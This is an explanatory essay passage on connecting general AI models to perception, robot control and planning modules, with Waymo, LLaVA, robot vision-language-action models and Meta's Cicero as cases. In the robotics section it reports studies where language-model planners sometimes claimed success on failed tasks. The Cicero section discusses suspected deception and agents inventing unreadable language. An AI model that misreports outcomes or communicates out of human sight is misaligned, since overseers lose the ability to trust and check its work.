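Ordinary driving rarely provides examples of emergencies. Waymo now generates many in closed-loop simulations, where other cars respond to what its software does, and trains the software on them by reinforcement learning. Waymo also needs to show that the trained software is safe before it carries passengers, which takes time however well the software's parts are connected.

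Waymo started its driverless service without waiting for the new design. In October 2024 it was already serving hundreds of thousands of riders a week (Waymo, 2024), while Anguelov still described a Waymo foundation model, a large model for the whole system, as "an opportunity". Some of the links between modules in its cars may have been learned by then, because the company changed its software gradually. But a mixed system was evidently good enough to start a business, even if the company later found that fewer, larger models were easier to maintain and improve.

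General vision-language models don't seem to have started the shift to learned connections. UniAD joined its modules without one, and Elluswamy said Tesla changed its approach because good driving is hard to write into code. Driving researchers first borrowed the training method of language models. Vanhoucke, in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, describes MotionLM, a 2023 Waymo system that predicts the next movement of cars and pedestrians much as a language model predicts the next word. Its performance improved with more data and larger models, but it learned about movement and did not start with general knowledge.

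Waymo tested a more direct use of a general model in 2024 with EMMA, a research system built on Gemini that turned camera images into a planned path. It could handle complicated scenes, but it was poor at spatial reasoning and needed a lot of computing power. Dolgov called designs like EMMA easy to start with but "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale.

The vision-language model in Waymo's current system has a smaller role. It is too slow for real-time control and not good enough at judging space, so Waymo uses it for hints about unusual situations. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, the fast encoder may find nothing in the way, while the vision-language model can signal that the car should turn around. Generality helps here because engineers could never write a rule for every unusual event on the road.

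To get this benefit, Waymo trained the model further on driving data and joined it to the decoder through learned vectors. Research systems that use vision-language models for driving often connect the model in a similar way, according to *MOJITO* (2026), which criticizes them for passing compressed vectors one way to a separate planner. In these systems, the general model supplies knowledge about unusual situations, but engineers still have to train the connection that lets the planner use it.

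## Joining sight to language models

The vision-language model in Waymo's cars builds on earlier work in which researchers joined image software to language models. They reported which parts stayed frozen, how many weights they trained and how much data they used, so this case shows how much training and data a learned connection took.

### From pixels to word vectors

Most of these systems have an image encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder, a network already trained on pictures, divides an image into small squares called patches and turns each one into a vector. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) examines a version of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, whose encoder produces 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each.

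A language model also begins by turning every token into a vector, in this case one of 4,096 numbers. The projector converts the encoder's vectors into vectors of that size. The simplest kind is a single matrix of weights W, which turns an image vector z into h = Wz. Each number in h is a weighted sum of the numbers in z. In a tiny example with z = (2, 1), the projector could compute

h = (1×2 + 0×1, 0×2 + 3×1, 1×2 − 1×1) = (2, 3, 1)

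This matrix has six weights. A full-size one has 1,024 × 4,096, or about 4.2 million. This version of LLaVA uses two layers, with about 21 million weights in total.

The system places the 576 projected vectors next to the vectors for the user's question, and the language model processes them all as if they were words. The projected vectors don't have to match any real word. The vector for a patch of tomato skin could fall somewhere between those for "ripe" and "bruised", so projected vectors can carry details that a written caption would lose.

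To train the projector, researchers show the system a picture and have it predict the caption one token at a time. If the next word is "tomato" and the model gives it a probability of 1%, the error is −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6. If a change to the projector's weights, W, raises the probability to 50%, the error falls to 0.7. The gradient reaches W even when the language model is frozen.

### What the first links cost

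*Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) used a more elaborate link. The DeepMind team froze an image encoder and a language model with 70 billion weights, then inserted new layers between the language model's existing ones. Each new layer drew information from the image and multiplied its output by tanh(α), where α is a trained number that starts at zero. Since tanh(0) = 0, the new layers had no effect at first, so training began with the language model's abilities intact.

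In tests on a smaller Flamingo, training the language model's weights as well, instead of freezing them, lowered the overall score from 70.7 to 62.7, apparently because the model lost some of what it had learned from text.

*BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) took much less computation to train. It froze both large models and trained a small network between them to pick out the visual information most relevant to text. This network reduced an image from as many as 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers to 32 vectors of 768, less than a tenth as many numbers. Training the largest version took under nine days on one machine with 16 graphics processors. BLIP-2 scored 65.0% on a standard test of questions about pictures, compared with 56.3% for the largest Flamingo. Flamingo did better on questions that also required outside knowledge, possibly because its language model was larger.

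A few months later, Liu, Li and colleagues introduced the original LLaVA in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). Its projector was a single matrix, which they trained first by itself on captioned pictures and then together with the language model on example conversations about pictures. GPT-4 wrote those conversations from captions and the coordinates of labelled boxes, without access to the pictures. According to the tutorial notes *Large Multimodal Models* (2023), training the matrix alone was enough for the chat demonstration, though it took longer.

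| System | Frozen parts | Weights trained | Data used to train the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo, largest version | Encoder and language model | 10.2 billion | 43 million web pages, 2.1 billion image-text pairs, 27 million short videos |
| BLIP-2 | Encoder and language model | 188 million | 129 million images with captions |
| LLaVA, first stage | Encoder and language model | One matrix, a few million | 595,000 image-text pairs |
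| LLaVA, second stage | Encoder | The matrix and the whole language model | 158,000 examples written by GPT-4 |

The amount of data fell more than a thousandfold in a year, but the comparison overstates LLaVA's advantage. Flamingo also handled video and could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. OpenAI had already trained LLaVA's encoder, CLIP, to match pictures with their captions. Much of the work of relating sight to language was therefore done before anyone trained the projector, and the table leaves out the resources that work required.

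### Training on pictures and text together

Developers have since moved away from freezing. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports that most modern models still start with a pretrained encoder, which developers commonly train jointly with the language model. Mixing ordinary text into the training helps the language model keep its earlier abilities. Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5*, one of the leading open models trained this way, did better when its training included images from the start.

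A few developers have dropped the encoder. Google's Gemma 4 12B feeds patches of raw pixels through a simple layer into the main network, which has to learn to process images itself. Chen and colleagues, mostly at the Chinese company Tencent, trained matched models with and without an encoder, the largest with 44 billion weights. Both kinds predicted plain text equally well. On text that accompanies images, the models without an encoder needed about 1.6 times as much computation to reach the same error at the largest scale tested, but the gap was closing.

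If the trend continues, the two designs will perform equally well when trained with about 6 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, less than a thousandth of what Kimi K2.5's training took. Chen and colleagues expect the crossover to require much more computation for captions, screenshots and text inside images.

Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, tested what a pretrained encoder contributes by shuffling the patches of each image. On shuffled images, small models with and without an encoder predicted the accompanying text almost equally well for five of six kinds of image. On intact images, the model with the encoder did better, so its advantage came from using the arrangement of the patches, which matters most for reading. When the answer included digits from a document, seeing the image raised accuracy on those digits from 62% to 90% for the model with the encoder, but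 by only two or three percentage points for the model without it.

Larger models without encoders, including Gemma 4 12B, had learned to use most of this information. A single network can therefore learn to process images without a separate vision subsystem, as the unified version of the learned-connection view predicts. But the joined design spread first, and most developers still use it.

### Visual information that models fail to use

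In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence of a problem with these links. They joined each of four image encoders to the same language model, training only the projector, and compared each combined system with its encoder alone on six visual tasks.

In one task, the first picture has one dot and the second has four, and the system has to choose which of the four marks the same point in the scene as the first. To test the encoder alone, the researchers compared its vector for the first dot with its vectors for the other four and took the closest match. They gave the combined system the same pictures as a multiple-choice question. They also ran it with a blank image to see how well it could do by guessing.

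These are the results for DINOv2, the best encoder on five of the six tasks:

| Task | Encoder alone | Joined to a language model | Joined, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the same point in two views | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Say which object is nearer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Match similar parts of different objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Match parts with the same use | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
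| Find the picture in the same style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Find the odd object out | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

On several tasks, the combined system did about as well as it would have without the picture. The language model was receiving the visual information but not using it. The researchers could still get good answers from the image vectors after the projector and through most of the language model's layers. They then gave each part the same amount of extra training, adjusting 16.7 million weights on 5,000 examples of a task, and training the language model helped most on nearly every task.

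The comparison is somewhat unfair to the combined system. The encoder test used the known positions of the dots, which the language model had to find, and the depth test added a network trained to estimate distance. However, Fu and colleagues found a similar drop in three widely used models whose encoders had been trained for the job.

Later work mostly supports their diagnosis, though the projector sometimes does harm. In *Lost in Embeddings*, projection made LLaVA's vectors worse for finding pictures of the same bird species. A correct match appeared in the top five results 17% of the time, down from 22%. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, projection raised the figure from 12% to 26%, perhaps because Alibaba had continued to train the encoder with the rest of the model.

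*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) measured how well BLIP-2 recognized objects at each stage. A simple classifier identified them with 98% accuracy from the encoder's vectors and 99% after projection, but the model's written answers were right only 38% of the time. The paper also found that encoders lost some information about how objects were arranged, so the language model does not cause every failure.

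Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how common each kind of failure is. They asked two models about the colour, material and shape of objects, then used small classifiers to check whether the models' image vectors contained the evidence for the right answer. The vectors contained it in an estimated 84% of the errors made by a version of LLaVA and 70% of those made by Qwen2.5-VL, with cautious lower bounds of 78% and 61%.

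*Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) gives the most precise account. It tested newer models with classifiers that had access only to what the model itself used to answer. When Qwen3-VL-8B had to match identical squiggles, it answered 41% of the questions correctly, while a classifier reading the model's internal numbers just before the answer got 64%. The model had compared the shapes, but its output did not reflect the result. When it had to match similar parts of different objects, the evidence was in the image vectors but never reached the point where the model produced its answer.

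Zhang traced the comparison to between 16 and 32 attention heads, small units that let one position in the input draw information from another. Training only these heads, about 0.02% of the model's weights, improved accuracy on the second task by 25 to 28 percentage points. In a model with eight billion weights, that share is about 1.6 million weights, fewer than a single full-size projector matrix has.

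It is less clear whether greater general ability would close the gap by itself. *Response Wide Shut?* found that using a larger language model did not solve the problem with fine-grained categories, such as similar species. In Zhang's squiggle test, the gap grew between the two smallest Qwen models and shrank between the two largest. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues offer some evidence for the general-model view, because the language models they tested could partly make up for weak visual features.

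Researchers need access to a model's weights for most of these tests, so the results come from open models. But *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) found a similar pattern of abilities in three commercial models. The models matched or beat people at recognizing ordinary objects but did very poorly on most tests of simpler visual skills. For example, they could name letters but did much worse when the letters overlapped. The best models of late 2026 may do better.

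### What the fast arrival of vision showed

Helm-Burger was right that vision would spread quickly, and the sceptics he had argued with were badly wrong. But his forecast was less bold than it may seem. He said he made it a couple of years before the 2024 exchange, and DeepMind published Flamingo in April 2022, so at least one laboratory may already have joined vision to a language model when he made the forecast.

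The case supports half of the learned-connection view. Every successful link was learned, and no language model worked out how to use an encoder from a written description, the way ChatGPT did with the tools in HuggingGPT. But learning the link was not much of a bottleneck, since training BLIP-2 took one machine nine days. The general model also made the link more useful, because its knowledge of the world could be applied to questions about pictures, and BLIP-2 generally improved with a stronger language model. GPT-4 also helped write LLaVA's training data, an early example of a general model helping engineers build a learned connection.

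The objector's reply, that images were "still a token prediction problem", explains much of why this was easy. The web contains billions of pictures with text beside them, and each word of a caption provides an immediate error for training the projector. But the phrase is slightly misleading, because these models usually take the picture as input and predict only the text. They therefore learn to use a visual detail only if it makes the next word easier to predict.

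That may also explain the failures. A caption might mention a tomato by the sink, but it almost never identifies which point on the tomato matches a point in another photograph. A model can also reduce its error without using the image. In one of Ge and colleagues' small models without an encoder, the error on documents fell by 0.83 during training. Replacing the image with plain grey never raised that error by more than 0.11, so nearly all the improvement came from better prediction of language.

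The objector was therefore right that success with vision is weak evidence about memory or agency. Captions are plentiful, but there is no similarly large record of which of today's facts an assistant will need in three months, or which early decision caused a long project to fail. Robot recordings are also scarce, which makes it harder to add movement to these models. Zhang's repair suggests that a missing connection can take little training to add even when it isn't learned from captions, but that training used questions with known answers. For memory and agency, someone would first have to find or create examples of the right behaviour.

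## Robots: whether instructions in words are enough to control a body

In the 2024 exchange, Helm-Burger cited several successes in using language models to control robots. Robots are also the hardest case for the general-model view, because a robot arm needs new commands many times a second and much of what it senses is difficult to put into words.

One of the best-known early successes was SayCan, which Google researchers introduced in 2022. Their robot, an arm on a wheeled base, had a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the apple". A language model with no training on the robot estimated how likely each description was to be the next step towards a request. A second network, called a value function, estimated how likely each skill was to succeed from the robot's current position. SayCan chose the skill with the highest product:

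score = p(description | request, steps so far) × p(success | current scene, skill)

Suppose someone asks the robot for a tomato while it is on the other side of the room. With invented numbers, the calculation might be:

| Skill | Useful next step | Likely to succeed now | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the tomato | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Go to the counter | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the sofa | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

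If the robot followed only the language model, it would try to grab a tomato it cannot reach. The value function rules that out, so the robot drives to the counter and scores the skills again there.

On 101 requests in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills 84% of the time and completed the task 74% of the time. The language model could therefore plan for a body it had never controlled, as the general-model view predicts. But it could only choose among skills that the researchers had already taught the robot, and it relied on a trained network to determine which ones were possible. It could not make the robot pick up a tomato gently, for example, unless the robot had already been taught a gentle version of that skill.

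### Three ways to connect a general model to a body

In later systems, developers trained the general model itself to move the robot. A vision-language-action model is a vision-language model trained further to output robot movements. The term comes from Google's RT-2, released in 2023. Google divided the range of each part of a movement into intervals and gave each interval a token, so the model could predict movements the same way it predicts words.

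A plan with 50 positions for each of seven joints needs many tokens (50 × 7 = 350). The largest RT-2 model, with 55 billion weights, ran in the cloud and updated its commands only one to three times a second.

The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* divides current systems into three designs:

| Design | What connects planning to movement | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | The network's own internal numbers | Training can adapt every part to the task | A large network is slow, and engineers cannot easily replace one part |
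| Slow reasoner and fast controller, trained together | Vectors | The controller can run faster than the reasoner | People cannot read the message, and a new controller needs more training |
| Planner and separately trained controller | Words, a path or a picture | Engineers can inspect the message and train each part on different data | The controller misses anything the message leaves out |

NVIDIA's GR00T N1, a model for humanoid robots, has the second design. Its reasoner runs 10 times a second and its controller produces 120 actions a second.

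For the third design, the survey gives a formula with two factors:

π(Aₜ | o₀:ₜ) = π_low(Aₜ | Iₜ, qₜ, zₜ) × π_high(zₜ | I₀:ₜ, ℓₜ)

Here Aₜ is the next batch of movements and o₀:ₜ is everything the robot has observed so far. The planner, π_high, chooses a message zₜ based on the request ℓₜ and all camera images up to now, I₀:ₜ. The controller, π_low, chooses the movements based on that message, the current images Iₜ and the robot's joint positions qₜ.

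The request appears only in the planner's factor. If someone asks for the tomato and adds that it is very ripe, but the planner's message is "pick up the tomato", the controller never receives the warning. The controller has its own camera, so it might still recognize that the tomato is ripe.

Taking logarithms shows why engineers can train the two parts separately:

log π = log π_low + log π_high

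The planner's weights affect only the second term, so their gradient does not have to pass through the controller. But engineers need training examples that include the right message, and the planner learns to reproduce those messages whether or not this controller can carry them out.

The message can be a path or a picture instead of a sentence, which can specify a position that would be awkward to describe in words. In the HAMSTER system, the planner draws a path across the camera image for the gripper to follow. Such paths are easy to label, so the developers could train the planner on cheap data from simulations and other robots. The robotics company Physical Intelligence gave its π0.7 model pictures of what the scene should look like after the next step.

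For simple movement around a building, an already trained general model may be enough. The Mobility VLA system needed no training for the robot's movements. A vision-language model processed a video tour of the building and selected the frame that matched the request, and conventional software drove the robot to the place shown in that frame.

Generating text before acting can help a robot even when it has no separate controller that takes the text as instructions. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 is a single network that generates its next subtask in words before moving. When researchers trained OpenVLA, an open model, to reason in text about its plan, the objects and the gripper's position before acting, its success rate rose by 28 percentage points without any new robot data.

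Walking robots provide some evidence for a closer connection, since the controller has to keep the whole body balanced while the arms work. LeVERB, which passes vectors to a trained whole-body controller, succeeded in 58.5% of attempts on its developers' benchmark, 7.8 times the rate of a simple planner-and-controller system. But systems with separate parts can also do well. In tests of WholeBodyVLA, a modular baseline succeeded in 64.0% of attempts and a version of OpenVLA in 56.7%. WholeBodyVLA itself, which combines a vision-language-action model with a separate movement controller, succeeded in 78.0%.

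### Smooth movement and slow reactions

Most of these systems predict a batch of movements at once, so a robot can move smoothly even if its model is slow. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes Google's first pair of models for robots, one for reasoning about the physical world and one for moving. According to the survey, the movement model took about 250 milliseconds to respond but could send 50 commands a second. At that rate, the robot would use 12.5 commands while waiting for a response, so each batch had to contain at least 13 to avoid pauses.

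A robot can receive commands at a high rate and still react slowly. If a tomato slips from the gripper, it falls ½ × 9.8 × 0.25² ≈ 0.31 metres in 250 milliseconds, so it may hit the floor before the first command that takes the slip into account arrives. A faster local controller could tighten the grip sooner, but someone has to program or train it to do so.

Each batch of movements also has to continue smoothly from the last. The robot pauses if it waits for each new batch, but if it calculates the next one while moving, the new plan may start from the wrong position and make the arm jerk. A method called Real-Time Chunking keeps the robot's next few movements fixed and fills in the rest of the new batch to match them. It works on existing models without retraining, so engineers can solve this part of the connection with a procedure instead of more data.

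### How a new movement module damaged a general model

In the gradient-blocking study described earlier, Driess and colleagues at Physical Intelligence attached a movement module with 300 million weights to PaliGemma, a Google model whose language part has about 2 billion. Internal vectors passed from the larger model to the module but not back.

The module used flow matching, which turns random numbers into movements. For example, the correct reach might be 30 centimetres and the random starting value 10. During training, the researchers mix the two, perhaps half and half to get 20, and the module learns to predict the difference, 10 − 30 = −20. When the robot is operating, the module starts from a random value and subtracts the predicted difference in a few small steps, which brings it close to 30. The real module did this for 50 future positions at once.

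The researchers compared several ways of training the system:

| Training method | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger model frozen, only the module trained | 0% on putting items in a drawer and on folding shirts |
| Module's gradients allowed into the larger model, as in π0 | Fast control, but the robot often ignored instructions |
| No module, movements predicted as tokens, as in π0-FAST | Followed instructions, but moved slowly |
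| Module's gradients blocked, larger model also trained on movements as tokens | Followed instructions, moved quickly and learned quickly |

The earlier tomato example shows how a module's random starting weights can damage a larger model. The vision software's weight a = 3 gave the correct distance. Suppose engineers attach an untrained controller with b = −0.5, so that the arm reaches −15 centimetres. The gradient for the vision weight is now

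∂E/∂a = 2(r − 30) · b · x = 2 × (−45) × (−0.5) × 10 = 450

Training would therefore reduce a, even though a was already correct. In a large model, training could damage far more than one distance estimate, including what the model has learned about the meaning of words.

If θ is the larger model's weights, L_token is the error in predicting text and coded movements, and L_move is the module's error, ordinary joint training uses

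∂L/∂θ = ∂L_token/∂θ + α · ∂L_move/∂θ

where α sets how much the module's error counts. Blocking the module's gradient removes the second term. The larger model still learns about movement from the first term, which is why this works when freezing does not. Physical Intelligence calls the method "knowledge insulation".

π0-FAST took about 750 milliseconds to predict one second of movement as tokens, which allows about 1.3 updates a second, compared with 10 for π0. In a test of sorting 12 objects from a table into two containers, π0-FAST took twice as long as the new method. π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance.

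The success rates are more mixed. In one set of tabletop tests in unfamiliar settings, the new method scored 0.55, π0 scored 0.49 and π0-FAST scored 0.45, each with an uncertainty of 0.09, so the ranking could be due to chance. On a simulated benchmark of 90 tasks, the new method succeeded 96.0% of the time. On another set of longer tasks, it succeeded 85.8% of the time, well below the 94.5% for a version of OpenVLA. The researchers usually made only ten attempts at each real-world task and were comparing their own company's methods with others.

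The frozen model's failure supports the learned-connection view, and the damage from careless training shows a problem for the general-model view. But the obstacle here was a poor training method, and researchers found a better one. Predicting both kinds of output added about 20% to the computation needed for training, yet the system learned so much faster that training took less time overall.

The researchers also found that the robot could follow instructions well without blocking the gradient if they mixed ordinary image and text examples into the training. *Rho* (Bagaria, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft model whose training lets the gradients through but changes the pretrained weights at a hundredth of the rate used for the new module. One update in ten uses questions about images. Including those questions raised the success rate on simulated two-armed tasks from 55.8%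 to 62.3% after 20,000 steps of training on the tasks, and from 65.2% to 67.3% after 40,000.

Freezing the vision-language model does not always fail, either. NVIDIA kept it frozen in GR00T N1.5 and reported that the system followed instructions 93.3% of the time on a set of humanoid tasks, compared with 46.6% for N1. The company also changed the vision-language model, the training data and the connection, so the improvement does not show that freezing is better. The next version unfroze the model's top four layers.

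### What each new robot still has to learn

Bagaria and colleagues report that existing models rarely succeed at unfamiliar manipulation tasks in new places without further training. Their own model trains first on recordings from more than a dozen kinds of robot, then on about 260 to 300 hours from the particular robot it will control, and finally on examples of the task.

In simulation, the middle stage roughly halved the number of task examples the model needed in the last stage. On a real two-armed robot that had to move a plug from one power strip to another, success rose from 60% without the middle stage to 77% after one pass through the robot's recordings and 87% after two. All three versions had the same training on the task itself.

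With about 150 examples, the models could do harder jobs some of the time, but not reliably. Rho packed a toolbox in 46.7% of attempts and put away small electronic parts in 60%, compared with 20% and 40% for the best competing model. With about 2,000 examples across six shorter tasks, such as flipping switches and unplugging wires, Rho and π0.5 each succeeded 90% of the time. The robots had 30 seconds for each attempt at these shorter tasks. An experienced person steering the same kind of robot usually needed less than 15, so the robot's body could move faster than its controller made it move.

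Similarly, Parada (2026) reports in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that a small version of Google's movement model can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Physical Intelligence has reported that π0.7 folded laundry on a type of robot for which it had no laundry examples. These results weaken the prediction that every new pairing of planner and body will cause a long delay, although the developers first trained the models on large collections of robot data.

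Tests of π0.5 suggest which parts of this ability come from general knowledge. Data from other robots and places mattered most when the robot worked in unfamiliar homes. Web data mainly helped with objects that did not appear in the robot recordings, and its effect on overall success was too small to distinguish from chance. Knowing what a colander is helps a robot choose the right object, but the robot still needs experience of movement to pick the colander up.

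Video may be a better starting point than language for that experience. Some researchers now begin with models trained to generate video and train them to predict movements and future images together. These models have already learned how scenes change over time. One such system, DreamZero, used about 500 hours of robot recordings. Its developers report that it made more than twice as much progress on unfamiliar tasks as leading vision-language-action models and adapted to a new robot from 30 minutes of unstructured practice. According to the survey, video-based models tend to be worse at reasoning and following language. If they keep improving, robots could still be built around a general model, but one that learned from video before words.

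### High scores that disappear when the scene changes

Benchmark success rates can overstate how well language is connected to movement. In LIBERO, the most common test, a robot arm carries out simulated tasks such as moving household objects. Several models now score above 97%, including some whose only robot training was on the benchmark's own examples.

Two modified versions of LIBERO show how little some of these models have learned. LIBERO-PRO moved objects slightly from their training positions, and OpenVLA and π0, which had scored above 90% on the standard test, fell to 0%. The newer π0.5 did better but scored only 38% on one group of tasks. In LIBERO-Plus, changing the camera angle or the arm's starting position cut success rates from about 95% to below 30%. Many of the models also largely ignored the instruction.

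Training data can cause this. If a scene with a tomato and a bowl always comes with the instruction to put the tomato in the bowl, then the instruction adds no information once the model has the image:

I(movement; instruction | image) = 0

The model can make perfect predictions without using the words, so the gradient does not push it to connect language to movement. The same thing happened with captions, where a model could reduce its error by predicting language without using the picture. More recordings of this kind would not help. Developers need examples that pair the same scene with different instructions, such as "put the tomato in the sink" and "leave the tomato and pick up the bowl."

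Driess and colleagues suspect that such patterns explain why their improved model still sometimes ignored instructions. This supports the learned-connection view's emphasis on data, but suggests that the variety of the data matters as well as the amount.

Tools may also help with unfamiliar scenes. In *Evolve Vision-Language-Action Model into an Agent with On-the-fly Tool-use*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) taught a movement model to call ready-made software that could brighten a dark image, estimate distances, turn the camera or reset the arm. They froze the original weights and trained a small add-on to choose tools, switching the add-on off when the model produced movements. The system's success rate was 20% higher than that of common alternatives in tests that included picking up objects in the dark from a new angle.

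Freezing worked here because the model could already control movement. The tools also matched many of the disturbances the researchers had added to their training examples, so the method may help less with unanticipated problems. Still, the result gives some support to the general-model view, because a movement model learned to use existing software without anyone retraining it.

### General models as directors

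Some systems still use SayCan's approach, in which a general model plans and something else moves the robot. Testing the planner alone requires making the movements easy. Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026), in *From Language to Action*, put ready-made language models in charge of a simulated household robot. The models had a memory of earlier tasks and could call tools to look around, go to a place, and grab or put down an object.

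The simulator supplied the names and positions of nearby objects, so the models did not have to interpret images. Objects attached to the arm automatically when it came close enough. The robot had to put a mug, a box and a cube on separate shelves, or swap two objects. The models completed some of these tasks, changed their plans after failures and used their memories of earlier attempts. But they sometimes reported success when they had failed, and sometimes did not acknowledge or complete later parts of a task.

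Those false reports matter because a general model is supposed to help by noticing mistakes. Whenever an action failed, the tools explained the failure in text, which is the form the models handle best. The models still sometimes misreported the outcome, and a bad camera or a narrow connection cannot explain those errors.

A 2025 test with a real robot had a similar result. In Butter-Bench, from the company Andon Labs, language models directed a robot vacuum cleaner through the steps of finding and delivering butter. The best model averaged 40%, while people averaged 95%. The models had most trouble with routes with several steps and with understanding what people around them needed. These models are now more than a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do in late 2026.

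Google has continued with the same division of work. Its 2025 planner could make detailed plans and call digital tools (Google DeepMind, 2025). The July 2026 version can direct tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, according to Parada, and can try to correct a step that fails. Developers can list a vision-language-action model as one of the planner's tools (Google, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). The planner passes instructions to a movement model that has learned to carry them out.

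Each side of the dispute predicted part of this design. A language interface is good enough for choosing and checking steps, while the links from sight to movement are learned. However, Parada gives no success rates, and The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* notes that, by DeepMind's own figures, the robots are slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks.

A general model can also control a robot by writing programs. Google's *Gemini 2.5 for robotics and embodied intelligence* shows how developers can use ordinary Gemini models to write code that calls a robot's functions. According to the survey, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Google introduced for robotics in October and November 2026, control robot arms by planning a task, then writing and running the code. Google has not published the details of how they do this.

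A large model could avoid much of the speed problem by writing code to control the robot. A program that checks the force on the gripper a thousand times a second can tighten the grip long before the model finishes its next sentence. The model would then act as the engineer who builds the connection, which is the second role Helm-Burger described. This should work well for movements that are easy to specify, such as moving to a measured point or closing the gripper until it meets a certain force. Folding a crumpled shirt is much harder to program, so the code would probably still have to call a movement model trained on examples.

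## How much of the joining engineers still do by hand

If general capability makes integration easier, engineers should need less hand-built software around a model as models improve. Few tasks allow a comparison over several years, but the board game Diplomacy nearly does. Meta built an elaborate system to play it in 2022, and by 2025 other researchers were using general models with much simpler software around them.

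In Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe on the eve of the First World War. Each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, and then everyone reveals their moves at once. One player's army can support another's attack, so players need allies, but nothing forces them to keep their promises. A good player has to plan moves and persuade others to help with them.

### How Cicero joined talking to planning

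Meta's Diplomacy-playing system, Cicero, used a language model to talk and a separate planner to choose moves. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe linking the two with "intents". An intent lists the moves Cicero plans to make and the moves it seeks from the player it is talking to. If the plan is to enter Bulgaria with another player's support, the language model writes a message asking for that support.

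The language model had 2.7 billion weights and had already had some general training on internet text. The researchers then trained it on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games between people. Those messages weren't labeled with intents, the moves the two players were about to make, so the team trained another model to predict them from the conversation. They used only turns in which the players seemed honest, because a lie would have paired a message with the wrong moves. On a small test, the resulting labels matched the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

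Information also had to pass from the conversation to the planner. For each player, the planner combined a prediction based on what people usually do after such a conversation with an estimate of what would benefit that player. In simplified form:

P(move) ∝ τ(move) × exp(Q(move) / λ)

Here τ is the probability that a model imitating human players assigns to the move, Q is the move's value to the player making it, and λ sets how closely the prediction follows τ.

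Cicero could take a promise into account without trusting it completely. Suppose England promises to withdraw its fleet, and the imitation model gives an 80% chance of withdrawal and a 20% chance of attack. If attacking is worth 0.1 more to England and λ is 0.1, the weight for attacking is 0.2 × e¹ ≈ 0.54, against 0.8 for withdrawing. The planner therefore puts the chance of an attack at 0.54 / 1.34, or about 40%. With λ = 1, the chance would be only 22%.

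Even with intents, the language model sometimes wrote nonsense or contradicted the plan, so the team added filters. A group of 16 classifiers caught 83% of nonsensical messages in a test. Another filter caught 65% of messages that did not fit the intent. A third removed messages that would hurt Cicero's position, for example by warning a player about a coming attack.

The intents improved the messages. Experts judged 93% of messages written with intents to be consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83% when the language model had only the conversation and the state of the board. But the intents could contain only moves, so the planner could not use them to make the language model ask a question or reveal information for strategic reasons. The team had considered richer intents, but these were harder to label and harder for the planner to choose.

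Training both halves together just to win could have led them to invent language that people could not understand. This happened in earlier experiments, where agents learned to communicate by playing with each other and did well at their tasks. End-to-end training has this problem whenever one of the parts has to work with people.

In 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people who did not know that one of their opponents was an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. Seven equal players would average about 14.3% each. Cicero finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

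### What the talking contributed

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this success came from communication. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the other seats, and Cicero won 20. But when Cicero suggested a move to a person who had planned something else, it persuaded them only 10.9% of the time, while people persuaded each other 21.1% of the time.

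The players knew that some opponents were bots and became good at identifying them. They suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, twice the rate for messages from people. By the researchers' measure, though, Cicero broke its commitments to people about half as often as people broke theirs to each other.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three copies could send messages and four could not. Being able to communicate added about 0.2 supply centres (the territories that decide the game) under the messaging condition where it helped most, and the true effect could have been zero. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres.

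These results suggest that Cicero won mainly because of its planner. Communication may still have helped it against people, who might have ganged up on an opponent that ignored them, but the researchers never tested this by silencing Cicero in those games.

### The argument over what Cicero proved

Cicero's success had started a similar argument before the 2024 exchange. In an online discussion, one commenter said that language models "can act as glue" that joins modules and makes them more general, and gave Cicero and SayCan as examples. Another participant was unimpressed, arguing that researchers could already make a system like this work for many specific tasks with enough effort.

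Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who have long argued that AI needs more built-in structure, credited Cicero's performance to its engineers. In an essay published days after Meta announced Cicero, they described it as a set of modules that a team of specialists had laboriously designed and fitted together. They pointed out that it depended on thousands of expert ratings and on hand-made data for particular faults, such as miscounting the units on the board. They also doubted that it would generalize, because they expected that it would need almost complete retraining to play on a map of Europe in 1400, and nobody had 125,000 human games on that map to train it with.

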